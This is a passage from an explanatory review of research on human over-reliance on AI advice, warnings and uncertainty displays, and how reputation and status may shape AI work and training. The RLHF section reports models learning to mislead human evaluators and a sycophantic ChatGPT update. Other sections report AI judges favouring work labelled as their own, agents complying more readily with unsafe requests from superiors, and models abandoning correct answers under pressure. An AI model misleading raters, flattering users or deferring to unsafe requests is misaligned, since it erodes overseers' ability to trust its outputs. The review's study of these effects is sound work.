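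This gap makes the causes of failures hard to identify. If physicians keep accepting wrong answers after a hospital adds a warning to its diagnostic system, a study that measures only reliance cannot show whether they need a clearer warning, more time to check or better reference material.

Blanchard and colleagues focus mainly on AI advisers that an organisation offers under its own name, such as an airline's chatbot. They think a branded interface may make it harder for people to judge how far to trust an answer, but say researchers have hardly studied this. They also point out that a company may display a disclaimer while advertising the same system as reliable. Their review found no study that shows whether the brand or the disclaimer has more influence.

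### Warnings, descriptions of failure and other aids

General warnings are the easiest aid to provide and have the weakest record. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated false claims. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study also over-relied on their assistant despite repeated warnings.

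Warnings sometimes reduce people's reliance on AI without making them more selective about which answers they trust. Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer and two other aids on 400 people solving logic and estimation problems. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each aid reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. This is predictable, since a warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't show people which ones to check.

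Descriptions of where a system tends to fail can show reviewers where to look for errors. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people such descriptions, they found more of the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately in three different kinds of task. If a model is 95% accurate on one task and 70% on another, telling the reviewer so would be far more useful than reminding them that AI can be wrong. But this is a single study, and an organisation can only describe failures it has already found.

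Another approach is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures to make people think for themselves reduced over-reliance. But reviewers can still defer after answering first, as the Air Force sergeants did. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians always answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. Because every physician followed the same procedure, nobody knows how many more right answers they would have lost if they had seen CORA's answer from the start.

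Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's verdict also leaves a record of their own judgment. If a reviewer sees the verdict immediately and agrees with it, the organisation can't tell whether it changed the reviewer's mind. With a first answer on file, the organisation can count how often reviewers switched to the AI's answer and, on cases with a known answer, how often that was a mistake. But reviewers must then do the whole task themselves, which may remove much of the reason for using an AI.

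Blanchard and colleagues report an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. The finding about sources seems to conflict with the dermatology results. This may be because sources help people who use them to test an answer but mislead those who take a source's presence, or its topic, as confirmation. Jain and colleagues' raters did best on cases the assistant got wrong when they saw quotations without a verdict, perhaps because the quotations then had no answer to confirm.

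Displays of uncertainty should in theory direct attention to the weakest parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three such displays and recorded whether participants looked anything up. The 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight difficult medical questions. For each, they saw a language model's answer, which was wrong for half the questions, along with links and a search panel. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on the words the model was least certain about.

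The diagram reduced outside checking. Participants who had it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty information. They also clicked on fewer links, although the researchers' analyses give different estimates of how many fewer. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that people can rely on a feature of an output instead of checking it, and it came from a display meant to encourage caution. The diagram also set out arguments for and against the answer, so the scores may not have caused the drop in checking. Accuracy was almost the same with the diagram (65%) as without any uncertainty information (66%). A search engine could not easily answer the questions, so participants may have lost little by searching less. The same drop in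 checking might reduce accuracy more on questions that a quick search could settle.

The shaded words raised participants' agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% but did not significantly change how often participants checked. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so participants followed it more often without becoming more selective. The single score did not significantly change agreement or checking, although it made participants less confident in their own answers.

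Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance in high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand their capacities and limitations. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a general warning, but the experiments give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much. The requirement about capacities and limitations is closer to the descriptions of failure that Cabrera and colleagues tested.

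These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems will apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

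## Whether the AI's work responds to what people expect of it

An overseer who misses errors can keep a false opinion of an AI system for a long time, but that opinion is self-fulfilling only if it changes the system's work. Among people, this can happen because low-status members adjust their own behavior to their status. The nurse on the ward round knows her status is low, so she speaks less and defers more.

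A language model that has finished training has no obvious way to respond to a reviewer's opinion of it. Its parameters are the same for every user, and nothing in them records what a particular reviewer thinks. It doesn't get tired towards the end of a shift or discouraged when a reviewer ignores it. Two reviewers with opposite opinions of the model who send it the same prompt can expect equally good answers, so the simplest version of the loop, in which people's expectations change the quality of the work, doesn't occur.

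A reviewer's opinion can still reach the model through the words they type. But encouragement in a prompt can change how much a model writes without improving the work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), one motivational wording shortened a model's answers from about 512 tokens (word fragments) to 363, and its performance score fell from 5.77 to 5.53. Another wording made its answers longer, but they scored slightly lower than answers to the plain prompt.

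People can also convey an expectation without stating it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told some that the chatbot cared about them, some that it had no motives, and some that it would try to deceive them. People who believed it cared wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer in turn. The difference grew as the conversation went on. The effects were larger for a chatbot built on GPT-3 than for a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

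This comes close to a complete loop, because the expectation changed the user's behaviour, which in turn changed the chatbot's. But the loop affected tone, not competence. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice more highly, although that doesn't show the advice was better.

Such an effect could last for the rest of a conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking and found that users and chatbots influenced each other. Over time, the largest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A model without memory of past conversations starts each new one without this influence, whereas the nurse remembers last week's ward round.

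### Fuller or shorter instructions

Someone who expects a lot from a model may write it more detailed instructions and so get better work. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much instructions matter by asking 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator. Each person used DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with another model secretly rewriting their prompts.

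Images from DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting were closer to the target than those from DALL-E 2, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and this gap widened with practice. To separate the effect of the generator from that of the prompts, the researchers ran each group's prompts through both generators. Giving the DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3 produced about half of the improvement, and the prompts that people had adapted to DALL-E 3 produced the other half. The adapted prompts did not significantly improve DALL-E 2's images, so the extra detail helped only a generator that could act on it.

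Automatic prompt rewriting was no substitute for this adaptation. It removed 58% of the benefit of using DALL-E 3, often because it added details that were not in the target picture or changed the user's meaning.

Participants did not know which generator they had, so they were responding to the images they saw rather than to the generator's name or reputation. The experiment therefore shows that better instructions improve an AI's work, but not that high expectations lead to better instructions.

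High expectations could even have the opposite effect. Jahani and colleagues describe a user's choice of effort with a formula in which the quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

The user does best by putting effort x = ln(θs/k) / (θs) into the prompt, where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and k is the cost of each unit of effort. In this formula, the best effort rises with capability only for fairly weak models, although the researchers write that it rises with capability. Once the best effort produces a quality above 63%, further improvements in the model reduce the effort worth making, because the model needs less explanation.

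The table applies the formula to a user with s = 1 and k = 0.05 whose model has a true capability of 0.5.

| Capability the user believes in | Effort on the prompt | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 96% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 78% |

A user who overrates this model explains too little and gets worse work, so the expectation is partly self-defeating. Overrating a much weaker model would instead lead the user to explain more and get better work.

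The closest tests with labels found little effect in either direction. When Morabito and colleagues described models as better or worse than they were, the quality of the finished work did not change. In Klesel and Messer's study, people wrote about as many prompts to a three-star chatbot as to a five-star one. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) found that users' expectations of a dialogue system were related to the length and success of their conversations, among other outcomes. One of these expectations was that the system would recognise only keywords, which may lead someone to type two words when a full question would have worked better. But the researchers did not assign the expectations, so other differences between users could explain the results.

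A model's reputation could plausibly change its work by changing the instructions people write, but this has not been proven. Researchers could test it by giving all participants the same model under different names and having judges who do not know the names score the results.

### Harder or easier tasks

An overseer may also give difficult work to a model they trust and routine work to one they doubt. Among people, this can make an expectation come true, because a junior employee who gets only routine work has less chance to learn. A fixed model doesn't learn from the work it gets, so its assignments affect its record but not its ability.

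Suppose two models are equally good, each answering 95% of routine questions and 70% of hard ones correctly, but the overseer trusts one more. The overseer gives that model 80 hard questions and 20 routine ones, and gives the other 20 hard questions and 80 routine ones. On average, the trusted model will get 75 right and the other 90. An overseer who compares these totals will wrongly conclude that the model they trusted is worse.

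An overseer who remembers impressive successes will draw the opposite conclusion, because the trusted model solves 56 hard problems and the doubted one only 14. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants raised their opinion of ChatGPT more after it solved a hard problem than after an easy one, so people may commonly judge models this way. Doing so would let the overseer's original preference sustain itself.

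The evidence that people assign work according to their expectations is indirect. Biswas and colleagues' participants let an AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, but they were not sorting questions by difficulty between two models. Even if overseers do sort work this way, their expectation that one model is better would not become true. Comparing the models on the same questions, or separately at each level of difficulty, would show that they were equally good.

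### Ratings that become training data

Expectations could change a later version of a model if developers use people's ratings to train it. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

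Companies also use ratings from ordinary users. OpenAI reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It says this and other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. ChatGPT's users normally know what they are using, so its reputation could affect their ratings.

But an inflated rating does not necessarily alter what a model learns. The usual reward model assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

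1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If both answers come from the same famous model, and its name adds the same bonus to each, the bonus cancels out. A general rise in thumbs-up ratings is similarly harmless if it affects good and bad answers equally.

A model's name could matter if raters compare answers from different models and can see which model wrote each one. If they favor a famous model for its name, the reward model, which normally sees only the text, might learn to score that model's style higher. Training would then push other models toward that style, whether or not it was better.

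A larger danger is that a model's good reputation makes raters check its work less. Suppose a rater compares a right answer with a plausible wrong one, choosing correctly if they check and guessing if they don't. A rater who checks half of such pairs will prefer the right answer 75% of the time, and one who checks a tenth will prefer it 55% of the time. In the formula above, the reward for being right rather than wrong falls from 1.10 to 0.20. The model's good reputation would then lead to its successor being trained with a weaker reward for accuracy.

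The successor might still look better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making the answers more correct. On programming tasks, human evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. With a more accurate reward, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often. The experiment didn't vary the model's reputation, but it shows how training on unreliable approval can make errors harder to find.

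Developers might not notice the damage that wrong labels do to a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human preferences after swapping some of the labels at random. In a small reward model, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. In a larger one, it took about 33%. But swapping 10% lowered the usual measure of accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The true share of wrong labels was probably higher than these figures, since the dataset's creators had agreed with their own raters only 63% of the time.

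Swapping 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when those labels were on the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when they were on the clearest pairs. Reputation would probably affect close comparisons most, because a rater who can't tell which answer is better has little else to judge by.

Raters might not notice the problem either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. This suggests that asking raters to justify their choices is a weak safeguard, though it doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong.

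AI models, which developers increasingly use as judges, can also respond to labels. Model names strongly affected the votes in Saraf and colleagues' experiment, but Chae and colleagues point out that this could reflect either the models' reputations or a preference for work labelled as the judge's own. In their experiment, they removed the names and labelled each piece of work as the judge's "own selection" or as another model's. The labels were often false, but all ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, with an average of about 4.9 out of 7, compared with about 4.5 for work labelled as another model's.

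Showing AI judges the models' real names does not always strengthen such favouritism. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared eight AI judges' rankings of answers to 200 medical questions when the models' names were hidden and when they were shown. Showing the names slightly reduced the judges' preference for their own answers, though the change was statistically significant for only one judge. Hiding the names, though easy, would not have removed most of the favouritism in this study.

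Each step in this chain is plausible, and some have experimental support. But none of these studies measured whether a model's reputation changed the ratings used to train it, or whether its successor improved or got worse as a result. If every step does occur, the result would most likely be a model that seems more competent than it is.

### Deference learned from human text

Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of writing about bosses and subordinates, so they could reproduce deference without having any stake in their own status. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a thesis by Emilio Barkett, tested this by adapting the experiment with the Air Force sergeants.

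Barkett had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano each rate how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. Each copy then learned its partner's role and rating and could revise its own rating. In one condition, the prompts described one copy as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee. Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each model moved its rating towards its partner's, in about 500 trials per row.

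| Pair and roles | First model moved | Second model moved |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, senior and junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, equal roles | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano as senior, GPT-3.5 Turbo as junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano as junior, GPT-3.5 Turbo as senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal roles | 75.7% | 77.9% |
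| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, no roles | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The roles clearly mattered when the two copies were identical. But the prompts described status and also stated whose judgement should take precedence. In a pilot that gave only credentials and expertise, the gap was six percentage points and could have been due to chance. The models may have been following instructions, which is closer to obeying formal authority than to expecting better work from a partner.

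Barkett concludes that differences in capability matter more than status, since GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred about three quarters of the time whatever its role. However, the stronger model deferred just as often when the roles were equal, so the weaker one may not have been responding to its partner's greater capability. A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more than two copies of the same model do, which leaves more room for their ratings to change. Barkett counted any change in rating above 0.01 as deference, so the percentages don't show how much the ratings changed. Barkett also didn't measure whether the revisions made the ratings more accurate.

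Models may also behave this way because their training text describes the original experiments, as Barkett acknowledges. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. It tested whether models would agree with a unanimous but wrong majority, as people sometimes did in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. When the researchers disguised the experiment, conformity was indistinguishable from zero in every model. When they named it, one model began to conform, and in some responses it stated the correct answer before giving the majority's answer instead.

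*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) studied longer conversations in which AI agents had paired roles, such as principal and teacher, and one tried to persuade the other. In all six models, persuasion succeeded more often when the persuader had the higher rank, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. With GPT-5, for example, the success rate was 18.2% when the persuader had the higher rank and 15.7% otherwise. Agents were also 2.0 to 3.7 points more likely to comply with an unsafe request from a superior.

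These effects are small, and larger models from the same family showed smaller gaps in persuasion. An AI judge decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and on a sample it agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5 not to defer to authority, the gap almost vanished, but success rates also fell below 2% no matter who was doing the persuading.

Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that the models are copying the dynamics of real conversations. In support, Vijjini and colleagues found that training on people's preferences hardly changed the effects. But the models they used for comparison had already been trained to follow instructions, so the deference could have come from that training rather than from the text the models were first trained on.

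If a model has learned to defer to people, a reviewer's low expectations of it could come true within a conversation. A reviewer who doubts the model may challenge its correct answers, and the model may then withdraw them. Wu found that, across 13 models, a median of 91% of choices changed when the experimenter pushed back after the model had chosen the better of two responses. These choices were matters of preference, so a change was not always a mistake.

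Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and a distrustful reviewer challenges 40 of its answers at random. If the model switches in half of those cases, it will on average abandon 18 right answers and correct 2 wrong ones, leaving 74 right. A reviewer who trusted the model and accepted every answer would have 90 right. Each reviewer's experience would support their original opinion, although the distrustful reviewer's challenges would have made the model's answers worse.

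This resembles the nurse's situation more closely than anything else a fixed model does, but no experiment here has tested it with reviewers who held different opinions of the same model. The studies show that assigned roles and pressure change a model's behaviour, but not that a reviewer's private opinion lowers the quality of the model's work.

A model's training text can also affect how it treats people. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on invented articles, reports and forum posts about people who use AI. The documents described the same tasks but gave the users different motives. Copies trained on accounts of exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies.

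They also trusted people less in a game where they could send money to a partner who might return some of it. After seeing ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, they sent an average of $0.08 out of $10 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The change in beliefs about users appeared even when the exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training text.

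Performance on standard tests stayed broadly similar, so this training changed the models' social behaviour rather than their competence. It also concerned what models learn about people, not about their own reputations. Still, it suggests how a widely shared belief could reach a model that cannot see any individual reviewer's opinion. Kumar and colleagues describe a possible loop in which people use AI models, reports describe how they use them, and the next models train on those reports. An opinion that a single overseer never writes down would not reach a model this way.

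### How teams with AI differ from groups of people

Status in human groups depends on a ranking that members largely share. The nurse and the doctors agree about who ranks above whom, even if the nurse thinks the ranking is unfair. But an overseer's ranking of AI models may be theirs alone. The same model can have high status with one overseer and low status with another, without either overseer's opinion affecting the model's answers to the other.

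People also compete for high rank because it brings autonomy and power, and they may stop trying if they have little hope of promotion, whereas a model has no career to advance. Barkett warns that models might seek status or resist losing it, but the experiment measured only how often they changed a rating. A poor reputation could hurt a model's developer by reducing its revenue and its supply of user feedback, leaving it with less to spend on the next model. A low expectation could therefore come true over several years, though through the company's finances rather than the model's behaviour.

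An AI model can work in thousands of places at once. If one copy misapplies a tax rule, the others will probably misapply it too, whereas an accountant's mistake usually affects only that accountant's clients. Asking a second copy to check the answer may therefore add little. If overseers everywhere trust the model because of its name and check the same few things, they can all miss the same error.

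Shared errors are also easier to discover if overseers pool their findings. Suppose 100 overseers each receive 100 answers from the same model, with the same mistake in one answer of each set, and each overseer checks five answers at random. Each has a 95% chance of missing the mistake, but the chance that all 100 miss it is only about 0.6%, so a common record of errors would almost certainly reveal it.
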